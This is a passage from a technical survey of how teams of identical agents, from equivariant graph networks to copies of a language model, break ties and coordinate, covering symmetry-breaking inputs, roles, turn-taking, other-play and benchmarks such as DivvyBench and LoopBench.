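In the designs above, the program makes the arbitrary choice after the message passing. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, propose making it beforehand and passing it to the network as an extra input. For an input $x$, the program draws an object $b$ at random from a set $B$ and runs an equivariant network on both. This breaks every tie only if every symmetry of $x$ except the identity changes every object in $B$. For the two drones, $B$ can contain just (1, 0) and (0, 1), since swapping the drones turns each object into the other.

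A smaller set of labellings leaves the network less to learn. In a ring of four agents with identical observations, there are 24 ways to assign unique identifiers, and the ring has eight automorphisms. If an automorphism turns one labelling into another, equivariance determines the network's response to the second from its response to the first. The 24 labellings therefore form three groups, and the network has to learn one response for each group. Xie and Smidt call the number of groups the degeneracy. Marking one agent with 1, one of its neighbours with 2 and the others with 0 gives only eight labellings, which form a single group. With continuous random noise, the number of groups is infinite.

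The set $B$ must also depend only on the input's symmetry, not on its orientation. Xie and Smidt illustrate this with a triangular prism, from which a network has to pick one corner. A half turn about the vertical axis gives a prism with exactly the same symmetries, but an arrow that pointed to a corner of the triangle now points to the middle of a side. $B$ must therefore stay the same under every transformation that preserves the symmetry group as a whole. These form the group's normaliser. The ring's eight automorphisms are their own normaliser among the 24 renumberings, so the set of marks meets this condition.

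For the prism, six arrows parallel to the sides of the triangle work, one for each corner. Xie and Smidt trained a network to map one arrow to one corner, and it then mapped the other five arrows to the other five corners. They also tested the method on barium titanate, a crystal that loses some of its symmetry when it cools below 403 kelvin. The network predicted no distortion until it was given an extra input, and then it reproduced the bent bond angle of 171.8 degrees. Xie and Smidt present these tests as a proof of concept, and each test used only one kind of input. The method assumes that the program can detect the symmetries of the input and of the desired output.

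### Probabilistic symmetry breaking

Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, aim for equivariance in distribution, which private random numbers also give. They prove that an equivariant network can produce any distribution of outputs with this property if it receives both ordinary noise and a randomly drawn renumbering that puts the graph into a standard form. A symmetric graph has several such renumberings (eight for the ring of four), and drawing one at random lets the network give interchangeable nodes different outputs.

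Finding these renumberings exactly requires finding the automorphisms. The practical method, SymPE, avoids this by sorting. The network computes a score for each node, and the program sorts the nodes by score, breaks any ties, and gives the $i$th node the $i$th vector from a learned list. If the hub of a star has the highest score, it always gets the first vector, and only the leaves' vectors depend on the tie-breaking.

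Lawrence and colleagues found in two tests that randomising only what is tied worked better than randomising everything. The first test used a network that generates graphs by gradually removing noise, scored by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network gives real graphs a higher probability. The original network scored 129.7, adding random noise to the nodes gave 126.5, and SymPE gave 30.3. In the second test, a network had to reconstruct random graphs from a compressed form. The error was 3.9 per cent without symmetry breaking, 2.3 with noise, 1.3 when the learned vectors went to nodes in random order, and 0.77 with sorting. (The results poster labels these figures as correct edges, but they only make sense as errors.)

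Breaking symmetry during training can also lead to overfitting. Honoré, Carballo-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching*, relaxed the equivariance of a graph generator by a controllable amount. The generator learned faster at first but tended to learn shortcuts that can cause overfitting. Morris and colleagues saw a similar sign in the drug task, where the noisy network had the highest accuracy on the training molecules but only the third highest on the test molecules.

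### Linked orbits in integer programming

An integer program is a problem of finding whole numbers that minimise some quantity while meeting constraints, such as packing items into as few bins as possible. If the bins are identical, swapping two of them gives an equally good solution, so their variables are interchangeable. About 32 per cent of the problems in MIPLIB, a standard collection, have such symmetries. In *When GNNs Meet Symmetry in ILPs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict a good solution from a graph with a node for every variable and constraint.

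They give the tied variables random numbers within each orbit, as in the numbering design above. They also handle linked orbits. With three items and three bins, there is one variable for each item-bin pair and one for each bin, making twelve variables in four orbits of three. Any symmetry moves all of a bin's variables together, so they can share one number. The same method would keep the scouts with their leaders.

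The table gives the number of ways to assign the extra feature in this small example, then the errors on two harder problems. The first is cutting customers' orders from steel slabs with little waste, and the second is spreading items evenly over bins. Each error is the number of wrongly predicted variables among the 50 or 90 per cent whose predictions are closest to a whole number.

| Extra feature | Assignments | Steel, 50% | Steel, 90% | Balanced bins, 50% | Balanced bins, 90% |
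|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57.7 | 113.9 | 50.6 | 91.1 |
| Random noise | Infinite | 34.7 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 80.2 |
| Different number for each variable | 479,001,600 | 35.2 | 79.8 | 13.4 | 81.6 |
| Numbers within orbits | 1,296 | 1.5 | 51.1 | 8.6 | 75.7 |
| Same numbers across linked orbits | 6 | 1.0 | 50.3 | 5.5 | 79.2 |

Adding numbers within orbits reduced the errors at every level shown. Linking the numbers across orbits reduced them slightly further in most cases, but increased the error on balanced bins at the 90 per cent level. Linking helped more with the constraints, reducing the total violation on balanced bins from 12.9 to 3.7.

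Chen and colleagues also used the linked version's predictions as starting points for CPLEX, a commercial solver. On the steel problem, the cost after 100 seconds was 13.7 with these starting points, compared with 37.8 without them. After 600 seconds it was 10.7, compared with 11.0. They report no solver runs with the other features, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from handling symmetry.

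### Equivariance to a chosen subgroup

Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*, use one fixed extra input for every graph. The designer first chooses a group $H$ of renumberings that the network should respect, then finds an input $v$ whose automorphisms are exactly those in $H$. If $h$ is a fully equivariant network and $f(x) = h(x, v)$, then for any $\sigma$ in $H$

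$$f(\sigma \cdot x) = h(\sigma \cdot x, v) = h(\sigma \cdot x, \sigma \cdot v) = \sigma \cdot f(x).$$

Other renumberings change $v$, so the outputs no longer have to follow them.

To build $v$, the program labels every ordered pair of nodes, giving two pairs the same label exactly when a renumbering in $H$ carries one to the other. For a ring where only rotations should count as symmetries, the label is the number of clockwise steps from one agent to the other. Labels on pairs cannot represent every group. For example, the twelve even renumberings of four agents (those made of an even number of swaps) can carry any ordered pair of distinct agents to any other, so all these pairs get the same label and the network is equivariant to all 24 renumberings.

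In a team, $H$ might contain permutations that swap scouts within a squad but none that move a scout to another squad. Two scouts in the same squad with identical observations then still get the same output if swapping them changes nothing else. If $H$ contains only the identity, every agent gets its own labels, which amounts to a unique identifier.

The choice of $H$ can greatly affect accuracy. Goel and colleagues predicted the three-dimensional positions of 16 body joints from their two-dimensional coordinates. On the skeleton graph, the error was 33.4 with no symmetry, 40.5 when the whole left side could swap with the right, and 49.5 when each left joint could swap with its partner independently. In a forecast of traffic at 207 road sensors, treating the sensors within each of two highway groups as interchangeable gave an error of 2.69, compared with 2.77 for an earlier, fully equivariant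 network. Using nine groups gave no improvement over that network.

### Agents with only local messages

In the published experiments, a central program has access to the whole graph. A team with limited radio range would have to do the same work by exchanging messages. Colour refinement is easy to do this way because it is already a form of message passing. Numbering the agents within a class is harder, because identical agents cannot order themselves without identifiers or random draws.

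The agents can rank themselves by random draws, as in the previous section, if each agent sends its draw and its colour to the whole team. In a line of 101 agents, this takes 100 rounds, and a lost message can give two agents the same rank.

| Method | What the agents would need |
|---|---|
| Numbers within orbits, or a default and exceptions | The colours and draws of the whole team |
| Symmetry-breaking set | The graph's automorphisms, and one object drawn for the whole team |
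| Sorted scores (SymPE) | The scores and draws of the whole team, but no orbits |
| Numbers across linked orbits | The graph's automorphisms, including which orbits move together |
| Chosen subgroup | A shared numbering and a table of pair labels, both loaded in advance |

The chosen subgroup needs the least communication, because each agent can look up the label just by knowing who sent a message. But the designer has to fix the team's size and numbering beforehand.

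In some layouts, agents can use local versions of the other methods that take little computation. In the ring of four, the agents can elect a leader by random draws. The leader marks itself with 1 and tosses a coin to choose which neighbour to mark with 2. This produces exactly the eight-object set above. In the team with two squads, L and M can each draw a random number and send it to their own scouts, which keeps the squads together without any agent computing an orbit. The scouts within each squad still have to break the tie between them.

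For an arbitrary layout, each agent would have to collect the whole graph and compute the automorphisms on its own copy. The computation takes little time. The program bliss, which Chen and colleagues used, took 0.05 seconds on problems with 420 variables and about six seconds on those with 23,000. Collecting the same graph at every agent before the links change again is likely to take longer.

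## Breaking ties with roles, turns or separate networks

Identifiers, random draws and numbers within an orbit reach the network as extra inputs. A designer can instead change who exchanges messages with whom, what each agent's duties are, when it acts, or which network it runs. Each change removes automorphisms or makes the policy depend on more than the graph, but still involves an arbitrary choice.

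### Changing the graph

Six agents in a ring with identical observations have 12 automorphisms and form one orbit. An obvious remedy is to add a hub, a seventh agent that exchanges messages with all six. This removes no automorphisms, because every rotation or flip of the ring keeps all six agents linked to the hub. The hub can act differently from the others, but those six remain tied. Other changes work better:

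| Change to the ring | Automorphisms | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | All six together |
| Hub linked to all six | 12 | Hub; all six together |
| Seventh agent linked only to agent 1 | 2 | {7}, {1}, {4}, {2,6}, {3,5} |
| Extra link 1–4 | 4 | {1,4}, {2,3,5,6} |
| Extra link 1–3 | 2 | {2}, {5}, {1,3}, {4,6} |
| Extra links 1–3 and 1–4 | 1 | Six orbits of one agent |

In the last row, agent 1 has four neighbours, agents 3 and 4 have three, and the rest have two. Agent 2 is next to 1 and 3, agent 5 is next to 4 and 6, and agent 6 is next to 1 and 5, so these three differ in how many neighbours their neighbours have. That separates agents 3 and 4, because one is next to agent 2 and the other is next to agent 5. Colour refinement therefore separates all six agents in three rounds, but a network that averages its messages still treats them all alike.

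Extra links use bandwidth, and agents with a short radio range may not be able to keep them. The choice of agent 1 is as arbitrary as an identifier, but it is stored in the wiring. The ties also return when a link fails. If link 1–4 fails in the last row, agents 1 and 3 are tied again, and so are 4 and 6.

### Roles

A role is a label such as "scout" or "carrier" that several agents can share. Assigning roles removes every automorphism that maps an agent to one with a different role. If agents 1, 3 and 5 in the ring are scouts and the others are carriers, six automorphisms remain and each role forms one orbit. If agents 1, 2 and 4 are the scouts, each agent is alone in its orbit, as when those three saw a target. In a complete graph, agents with the same role are interchangeable wherever the roles are placed, so ten agents that must all act differently need ten roles, which are then unique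 identifiers.

Unlike an identifier, a role can give useful information about the agent. If some agents are scouts, for example, the network learns one way of scouting from the experience of all of them, and a replacement can take over the job. However, the role must affect the network's input or the agent's permitted actions, not only the reward.

Roles fail when the only agent with a role breaks down. The remaining agents then have to choose a successor, which is a leader election if they are tied. Wang and Lawry caution that two agents can behave differently under one policy even if they have the same structural type. For example, a drone may always scout only because of its label.

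### Turns

If the two drones over the empty field choose one after the other, a shared greedy network can send them in different directions. Drone 1 has seen no move and flies east, and drone 2 flies west because it has seen drone 1 fly east. Their histories differ by the time drone 2 chooses, so swapping them is no longer an automorphism. Four agents that take turns can likewise always choose four different targets.

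Turn order distinguishes agents as an identifier would. Agents that are still waiting may all have the same observation, and only the schedule determines which of them moves next. The network never receives the order as an input, so it has to learn to take a free target rather than learn what to do for each of ten identifiers.

Ten agents taking turns need ten steps, but agents whose choices don't conflict can move together. In a ring of six where only neighbours must differ, agents 1, 3 and 5 can move first and the others second. Tied agents cannot work out this schedule by themselves, so the designer has to load it in advance or let them draw random numbers to set it. If drone 2 misses drone 1's move, it acts as if it were first and also flies east. An agent that stops responding holds up everyone behind it unless the others skip it after a set time.

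### Separate networks

The theorem on orbits also doesn't apply when each agent has its own weights. Random starting weights and randomly sampled actions during training usually make the networks differ.

Ten agents with separate networks have ten times as many weights as they would if they shared one network of the same size, and each network learns from only a tenth of the team's experience. A newly added agent has no trained network. If an agent is destroyed and nobody has a copy of its weights, anything only that agent had learned is lost.

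*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) lists several compromises between sharing one network and giving each agent its own. Agents can share only some layers, use different subsets of the same weights, or get their weights from another network. All of these use fewer resources than separate networks, but something specific to each agent still has to determine which layers or weights that agent uses.

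### When different behaviour pays

Amir and colleagues also work out which rewards make specialisation worthwhile. Agents divide their effort among several goals. One rule turns the efforts put into a goal into a score, and another combines the goals' scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best possible reward minus the best reward when all agents divide their effort identically. With four agents and four goals, the gains are:

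| Score of a goal | Team reward | Gain if agents can split their effort | Gain if each agent picks one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest score | 0.75 | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 | 0.25 |
| All six other combinations of lowest, average and largest | | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each goal needs only one agent, but the team must cover every goal. Four specialists earn 1. Identical agents do best by each putting a quarter of their effort into every goal, which earns 0.25. If each agent has to pick a single goal, they all pick the same one and earn nothing.

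More generally, when agents can split their effort between goals, specialisation brings no gain if spreading the same total effort more evenly over the agents never lowers a goal's score. Specialisation raises the team's reward if concentrating effort in fewer agents always raises a goal's score and the reward rises with every score, unless the best that identical agents can do is put all their effort into one goal.

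These gains don't account for random choice. If four agents each pick one of four goals at random, they cover all four 9 per cent of the time, so random choice would reduce the largest gain from 1 to about 0.91.

Amir and colleagues then trained teams with either separate networks or one shared network. In a one-step game without observations, the differences in reward after 12 million steps matched the predicted gains, with nine random seeds per setting. In a navigation task, where effort depended on how close an agent was to a goal, separate networks did better than the shared network only with the reward rules in the first two rows, as predicted. With some other rules they did worse.

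The advantage of separate networks also disappeared once agents sharing a network could sense one another, because they then learned to act differently from each other. A designer should therefore check what the agents observe before giving them separate weights.

### When the environment breaks the symmetry

Some learning methods relax equivariance only where the environment breaks a symmetry. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study a single learner that uses symmetries such as rotations. An equivariant network that has learned to reach a goal to the north can also reach one to the east, unless there is an obstacle on the eastern route.

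The error can spread because the learner estimates each state's value from the values of the states that follow. If the learner discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, a one-step error of size $\delta$ can shift the estimates by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree unusually strongly, a learned gate switches from an equivariant policy to an ordinary one. In a grid world, the method's lead grew as they added obstacles. On a simulated robot arm, the strictly equivariant learner became unstable or collapsed, and the gated one earned the highest reward. The paper's results on simulated robots are mixed, although it describes the method as consistently better there. An ordinary learner finished slightly ahead on the Hopper robot,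 and strict equivariance did best on Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact.

Chang and colleagues address symmetries that the environment does not really have, so their method would not separate the two drones. Swapping the drones does not change how the environment responds, so the predictors agree and the gate keeps the equivariant policy.

The quadrotors of Bousias and colleagues are a similar case. Their flight dynamics lack the geometric symmetry of the task, so an ordinary network converts the output of an equivariant one into controls. The quadrotors still share the weights of both networks, so the ordinary network does not break ties either.

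### Agents that have never trained together

The choice of which drone goes east is arbitrary, so separate training runs can settle it in opposite ways. Most multi-agent training uses self-play, in which agents learn by playing with copies of themselves or with the same teammates throughout. Researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, to test whether what the agents learned works with partners they didn't train with.

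Suppose two drones choose a direction once, at the same time, and earn 1 if they part. Drone 1 flies east with probability $p$ and drone 2 with probability $q$, so their expected reward is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

This equals 1 only if $p=1$ and $q=0$, or the reverse. Nothing in the task favours either convention, so we can expect each in half of the training runs. If drone 1 then meets a drone 2 from another run, its expected rewards are:

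| Policy of drone 1 | Own partner | Stranger with the same convention | Stranger with the opposite convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always east | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy for drone 1 averages more than 0.5 with partners from other teams, because half of those partners fly east and half fly west whatever drone 1 does. A team that always succeeds with its own members must always fail with half of the outside partners, while a team that does equally well with everybody succeeds only half the time, even with its own members.

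Private random numbers don't solve this problem. In one training run, the drones may learn that the one with the larger number flies east, and in another, that it flies west. When a drone from one run meets a drone from the other, they always fly in the same direction.

A learned convention can do worse than a safe action when agents from different training runs meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. After self-play, robots from different runs choose incompatible swerves and crash half the time.

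*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with the same structure. Two agents earn 2 if they both choose action A or both choose action B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses a third action, they earn 1. Agents that follow a convention of choosing A or B earn 2 with a partner they trained with but average 0 with strangers, so an agent that expects strangers should choose the third action. In this game, actions A and B are interchangeable, rather than the agents, and both agents need to choose the same action.

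### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train agents not to rely on such conventions. Their method needs a list $\Phi$ of the task's symmetries, meaning relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the dynamics and rewards unchanged. In each training episode, every agent gets its own random relabelling, so it can't count on its partner's "east" being its own "east". If $J$ is the expected reward of a pair of policies, training maximises

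$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Applying one symmetry to both agents leaves their reward unchanged, so relabelling only the partner gives the same average reward as relabelling both agents independently. Other-play therefore scores a policy as if each agent picked one of its relabelled versions at random.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers, nine worth 1 and one worth 0.9. Two strangers each pull a lever and earn its value only if they choose the same one. Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, but two strangers who each pick one of these at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever and earns 0.9 with anybody who reasons the same way.

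The drones have no such option. Relabelling drone 2's directions half the time replaces $q$ with $1/2$ on average, so the expected reward is $p/2 + (1-p)/2 = 1/2$ for every $p$ and $q$. All policies therefore score equally under other-play, and the drones have nothing to learn from it.

Other-play helps most in richer games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange information through limited hints. Swapping the card colours is a symmetry of the game. Agents trained by one self-play method scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from separate training runs. With other-play, they scored 23.93 and 15.32. Adding a second training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. In a small test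 with 20 members of a board game club, people scored 15.75 on average with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

Other-play requires the designer to know the symmetries beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can also have several best policies that don't work with one another. They prove that a rule for choosing among these policies solves the formal problem, but point out that the agents would have to agree on the rule in advance, which is the kind of arbitrary convention that other-play was meant to avoid. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) adds that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners that use them.

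### Successors of other-play

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn the relabellings instead of requiring a list of them. They train several good self-play policies, then search for relabellings of actions and observations that turn these policies into equally good ones. The relabellings don't have to preserve the game's dynamics, so they cover more kinds of convention.

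In two-player Hanabi, self-play agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 colour permutations averaged 8.61, and other-play with 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64. This gain came with only a small drop in the score with the agents' own partners, from 24.04 to 23.74. The result was much less favourable in the cooking game Overcooked V2. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with their own partners fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became worse at the game.

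Forkel and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of symmetries. They reward agents for acting more randomly during training, then have them act greedily afterwards. They prove that, when this reward is strong enough, idealised training always reaches the same policy, which respects all the symmetries of the task. In two-player Hanabi, raising the reward's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the agents' score with partners from other training runs (cross-play) from 15.45 to 24.45, while their score with the partners they trained with barely changed.

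The method can miss the best policy when that policy needs reliable partners. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, give up 8 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The light helps only if they already agree on what it means, so without a convention the best policy is to show the animal and earn 2 points. With enough randomness in training, Alice learned to take the 1 point, because she couldn't rely on Bob to guess correctly even after seeing the animal.

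### Settling the tie during the encounter

Strangers can sometimes break a tie using something they both observe after they meet. Muglich and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose one of three identical levers, twice, and earn 1 point for each match. After the first round, each sees the other's choice. If they matched, they repeat it. If they didn't, exactly one lever is unused, and both switch to it. They match with probability 1/3 in the first round and always in the second, for an average total of 4/3 points. They need no prior agreement, because the first round makes one lever different from the other two.

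This fails with two levers. After a match, two agents will match again whether they both repeat or both switch. But an agent that learned to repeat won't match one that learned to switch, and other-play gives agents no reason to prefer either habit.

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let each agent see where its partner is looking. In their card game, two agents have seven steps to point at any of five cards, then each privately picks one, and they succeed if they pick the same card. Agents trained with other-play succeeded one time in five, which is chance, even with the partner they trained with. Agents trained with ordinary self-play always succeeded with their training partner but were at chance with strangers.

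Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, combines other-play with a map of the partner's visual attention and a training signal that rewards looking at the objects the partner will look at next. Averaged over 48 training runs, it succeeded in 87 per cent of games with its own partner and 82 per cent with unfamiliar partners. Removing any of the three parts reduced success with unfamiliar partners to chance. In a foraging task where two agents must pick up each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. Both tasks require the agents to converge on one target, and the researchers leave division of labour to future work.

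Turns can break the tie between two drones that need to go to different sides. If one drone visibly moves first, the other can take the free side without knowing any convention. The order has to come from the situation, such as which drone arrives first, because drones from different training runs might have learned conflicting schedules and both try to move first.

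## Teams of identical language-model agents

Many teams now consist of copies of one language model, each working from its own written prompt. A language model reads a text in order, computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, which corresponds to greedy actions. At higher temperatures it draws a word at random, and unlikely words come up more often as the temperature rises.

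The theorem on orbits does not apply directly to language models, because they are not permutation-equivariant. Changing the order of the neighbours' messages in the prompt can change the answer. However, copies with the same weights, prompt and temperature have the same probability distribution over answers. At temperature 0 they give the same answer, and at higher temperatures the birthday bound on independent sampling limits how often they can choose different targets in one step.

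Language-model agents are interchangeable only if their prompts match word for word. Suppose four copies of a model form a ring, and each prompt has one line for the left neighbour's message and one for the right neighbour's. At temperature 0, copies that start from the same text send the same messages, so their prompts stay equal and none of them can become the only leader, by Angluin's argument about identical machines. If the prompts list the senders by name, they differ from the first message on.

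Prompts can differ in ways that no designer intended. Suppose three copies of a model read the same transcript, with everyone's messages in a fixed order, except that each copy sees its own messages marked "you". Each copy finds "you" at a different place in the list, so that place uniquely identifies it. Time stamps, file paths and tool results can also distinguish copies. But copies with different prompts may still behave alike, and in the experiments they often did.

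### Two copies and eight targets

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest test, because they also tried prompts without any distinguishing label. In their benchmark, DivvyBench, competitive episodes use the earlier task with eight targets and ten steps, in which two copies must choose different targets without exchanging messages. In cooperative episodes, both copies must choose the same target at the same step. Mixed episodes contain four targets of each kind. Most tests used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, at temperature 0.7, with 150 episodes of each kind.

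In the standard prompt, one copy is called the Leader and the other the Follower, and they are numbered A0 and A1. These labels meant the copies were not interchangeable, but alone they helped little. In a version with coloured balls, at temperature 0, copies with ordinary prompts never finished a competitive episode, with or without labels. Both reached for the same ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. The labels did not specify which balls each copy should take.

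A common remedy is to have each agent predict its partner's action and respond to that, but this works poorly between copies. If both expect the partner to take the red ball, both take the blue one. In competitive episodes, the copies correctly predicted their partner's first choice 34 per cent of the time and later choices 31 per cent of the time, even though they had seen the partner's earlier moves by then. In cooperative episodes they were right 92 per cent of the time, but there they could also succeed without predicting anything.

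The table gives the percentage of episodes that the copies finished:

| Instructions to each copy | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| Reject plans that rest on an arbitrary convention | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 53.3 |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

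The second row uses a method that other researchers designed for agents without a shared convention. It does badly because the agents need some arbitrary convention to divide eight equivalent balls, and the method rules out all such conventions.

Theory of Scene is Yuan and colleagues' own method. Each copy first writes down the state of the scene, then whether the roles already divide the work, and then what each target requires. The prompt supplies a rule for each case. If targets need every agent, all the copies take the first one in an order that each can work out for itself, such as list order. If a target needs exactly one agent, each copy takes the share that belongs to its role. Part of the gain therefore comes from the designers, who put both an identifier and a rule for using it in the prompt. The copies still have to recognise which rule applies. Without the step that works out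 what each target requires, they finished 83 per cent of competitive episodes, 76 per cent of cooperative ones and 18 per cent of mixed ones.

By the earlier calculation, two identical copies choosing at random would finish 98 per cent of competitive episodes in time. In mixed episodes, they would finish 95 per cent if they took the cooperative targets in list order and chose the rest at random. Every method in the table except Theory of Scene did much worse in both kinds of episode, although all of them had labels, so the symmetry limit does not explain their failures. The copies put most of their probability on the same few targets, and an even spread would have worked better. Theory of Scene barely beats random choice on success, but it wastes fewer steps, about 15 per cent against roughly 30 per cent in competitive episodes.

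Yuan and colleagues then kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only the labels. These are the percentages of competitive episodes that the copies finished:

| Temperature | Identical prompts | Numbers A0 and A1 | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.7 | 12.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| 1.0 | 11.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The method breaks down when the prompts are identical, but cooperative episodes still succeed every time, as the theory predicts. Raising the temperature recovers little of the 98 per cent that random draws would give, so temperature is a poor way to randomise a choice. If a designer cannot label the agents, a program that randomly draws a target for each copy would work much better.

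The two agents in the experiment took a target in about a fifth of the steps and finished one episode out of 150, although identical copies given identical prompts at temperature 0 should have collided at every step. Rounding differences in the software that ran the model, or some leftover difference in the prompts, could have made them act differently.

### Other differences between the copies

Reordering a list is enough to make two copies act differently. In another test, Yuan and colleagues reversed the list of targets for one copy. The copies that simply took the most useful action finished 94.7 per cent of competitive episodes, up from 40.7, and no cooperative ones, down from 96.7. Each copy strongly tended to choose from the top of its own list, which confirms that the model is not equivariant. Reversing one list gives a designer a simple way to break a tie, but it also prevents the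 matching choices that cooperative episodes need.

Using different models does not guarantee different behaviour. When Gemma-4-26B replaced one of the two Qwen copies and both agents took the most useful action, the pair finished 53.3 per cent of competitive episodes, still far below the result with dice. Giving the two copies different roles through their instructions worked better. When one copy took the most useful target and its partner predicted and avoided that choice, they finished 97.3 per cent of competitive episodes and 88.7 per cent of cooperative ones.

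We can measure how different the copies' behaviour is by the distance between their distributions. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities with which the two copies choose target $k$ out of $K$, and let $m_k$ be the smaller of the two. The total variation distance is

$$\delta = 1 - \sum_k m_k,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no target in common. The copies choose the same target with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Each term is at least $m_k^2$ and at most $m_k$, so

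$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{K} \;\le\; \sum_k m_k^2 \;\le\; \sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; \sum_k m_k = 1 - \delta.$$

The left inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For $\delta = 0$ and eight targets, it gives the earlier bound of 7/8 on the chance of choosing differently. Certain success requires $\delta = 1$ for splitting and $\delta = 0$ for meeting, so a team that faces both kinds of target has to change $\delta$ from one step to the next. On the first step, Theory of Scene had a distance of 0.78 in competitive episodes and 0.00 in cooperative ones. For the copies that took the most useful action, the distance changed less, from 0.31 to 0.01.

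Sometimes a tie matters only when the team grows. Yuan and colleagues also used a game in which agents harvest whole units from a pool of 100, and the remainder doubles after each round, up to a maximum of 100. The team can take 50 units per round indefinitely. Five agents can all do the same thing and take 10 each. With 100 agents the fair share is half a unit, so half of the agents have to take one unit and the other half nothing. The agents were numbered, so they could use the numbers to decide who takes a unit. If each agent instead tossed a fair coin to decide, the team would do nearly as well, because the total harvest would be between 40 and 60 units about 96 per cent of the time.

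### Rings with two colours

Colouring a ring with two colours is a harder test, because the agents have to break the tie repeatedly and see only their neighbours. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) puts copies of a model on rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents, and each agent chooses one of two colours at every step. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the best possible result is one conflict. If all the agents start with the same colour and each switches whenever a neighbour shares its colour, they all switch together for ever.

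Each copy saw its own colours and its neighbours' colours from all earlier steps, and it could leave itself a private note for the next step. A run lasted 15 steps, with five runs per setting at temperature 1.0. The score is 100 if the ring has one conflict throughout and 0 if it never improves on its starting state. For comparison, Parsaee and colleagues ran four simple programs, and the table includes two of them:

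| Agents in the ring | o3 | GPT-4.1 Nano | Random choice | Update with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.5 | 1.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 4.4 | 54.4 | 80.0 |
| 11 | 69.9 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 83.2 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the loop, but GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model without long reasoning, did not. The program that updates with probability 0.3 scored higher than o3 on all three rings, and the program that chooses at random came close to o3 on the two smaller ones. However, o3 almost never made things worse after reaching a good state, while both programs regularly did.

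These copies were not interchangeable either, because every prompt contains the agent's number and its neighbours' numbers. A typical strategy in o3's notes was to wait one turn before switching colour, in case the neighbours resolved the conflict. If every copy follows that rule, they all wait and then all switch, so the rule alone cannot break the tie. It works only once some copies hold their colour while others still switch. In the five-agent run that Parsaee and colleagues describe, three copies had adopted notes about holding their colour and the other two had not. Sampling or the agents' numbers could have produced this difference.

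GPT-5.1 used the numbers openly. In a small trial on the ring of three, one copy noted that the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others stay. If all three agents have the same colour, this rule leaves only the one unavoidable conflict after one step. The weaker models had the same numbers in their prompts but did not use them. They could apply a strategy more easily than find one. o3-mini, which had always failed on this ring, succeeded in two of three trials when Parsaee and colleagues put o3's final notes into its prompts.

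### Dining philosophers

In 1965 Edsger Dijkstra described a problem in which several programs compete for the same resources. In its usual form, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each holds it and waits forever for the right one, which is called a deadlock.

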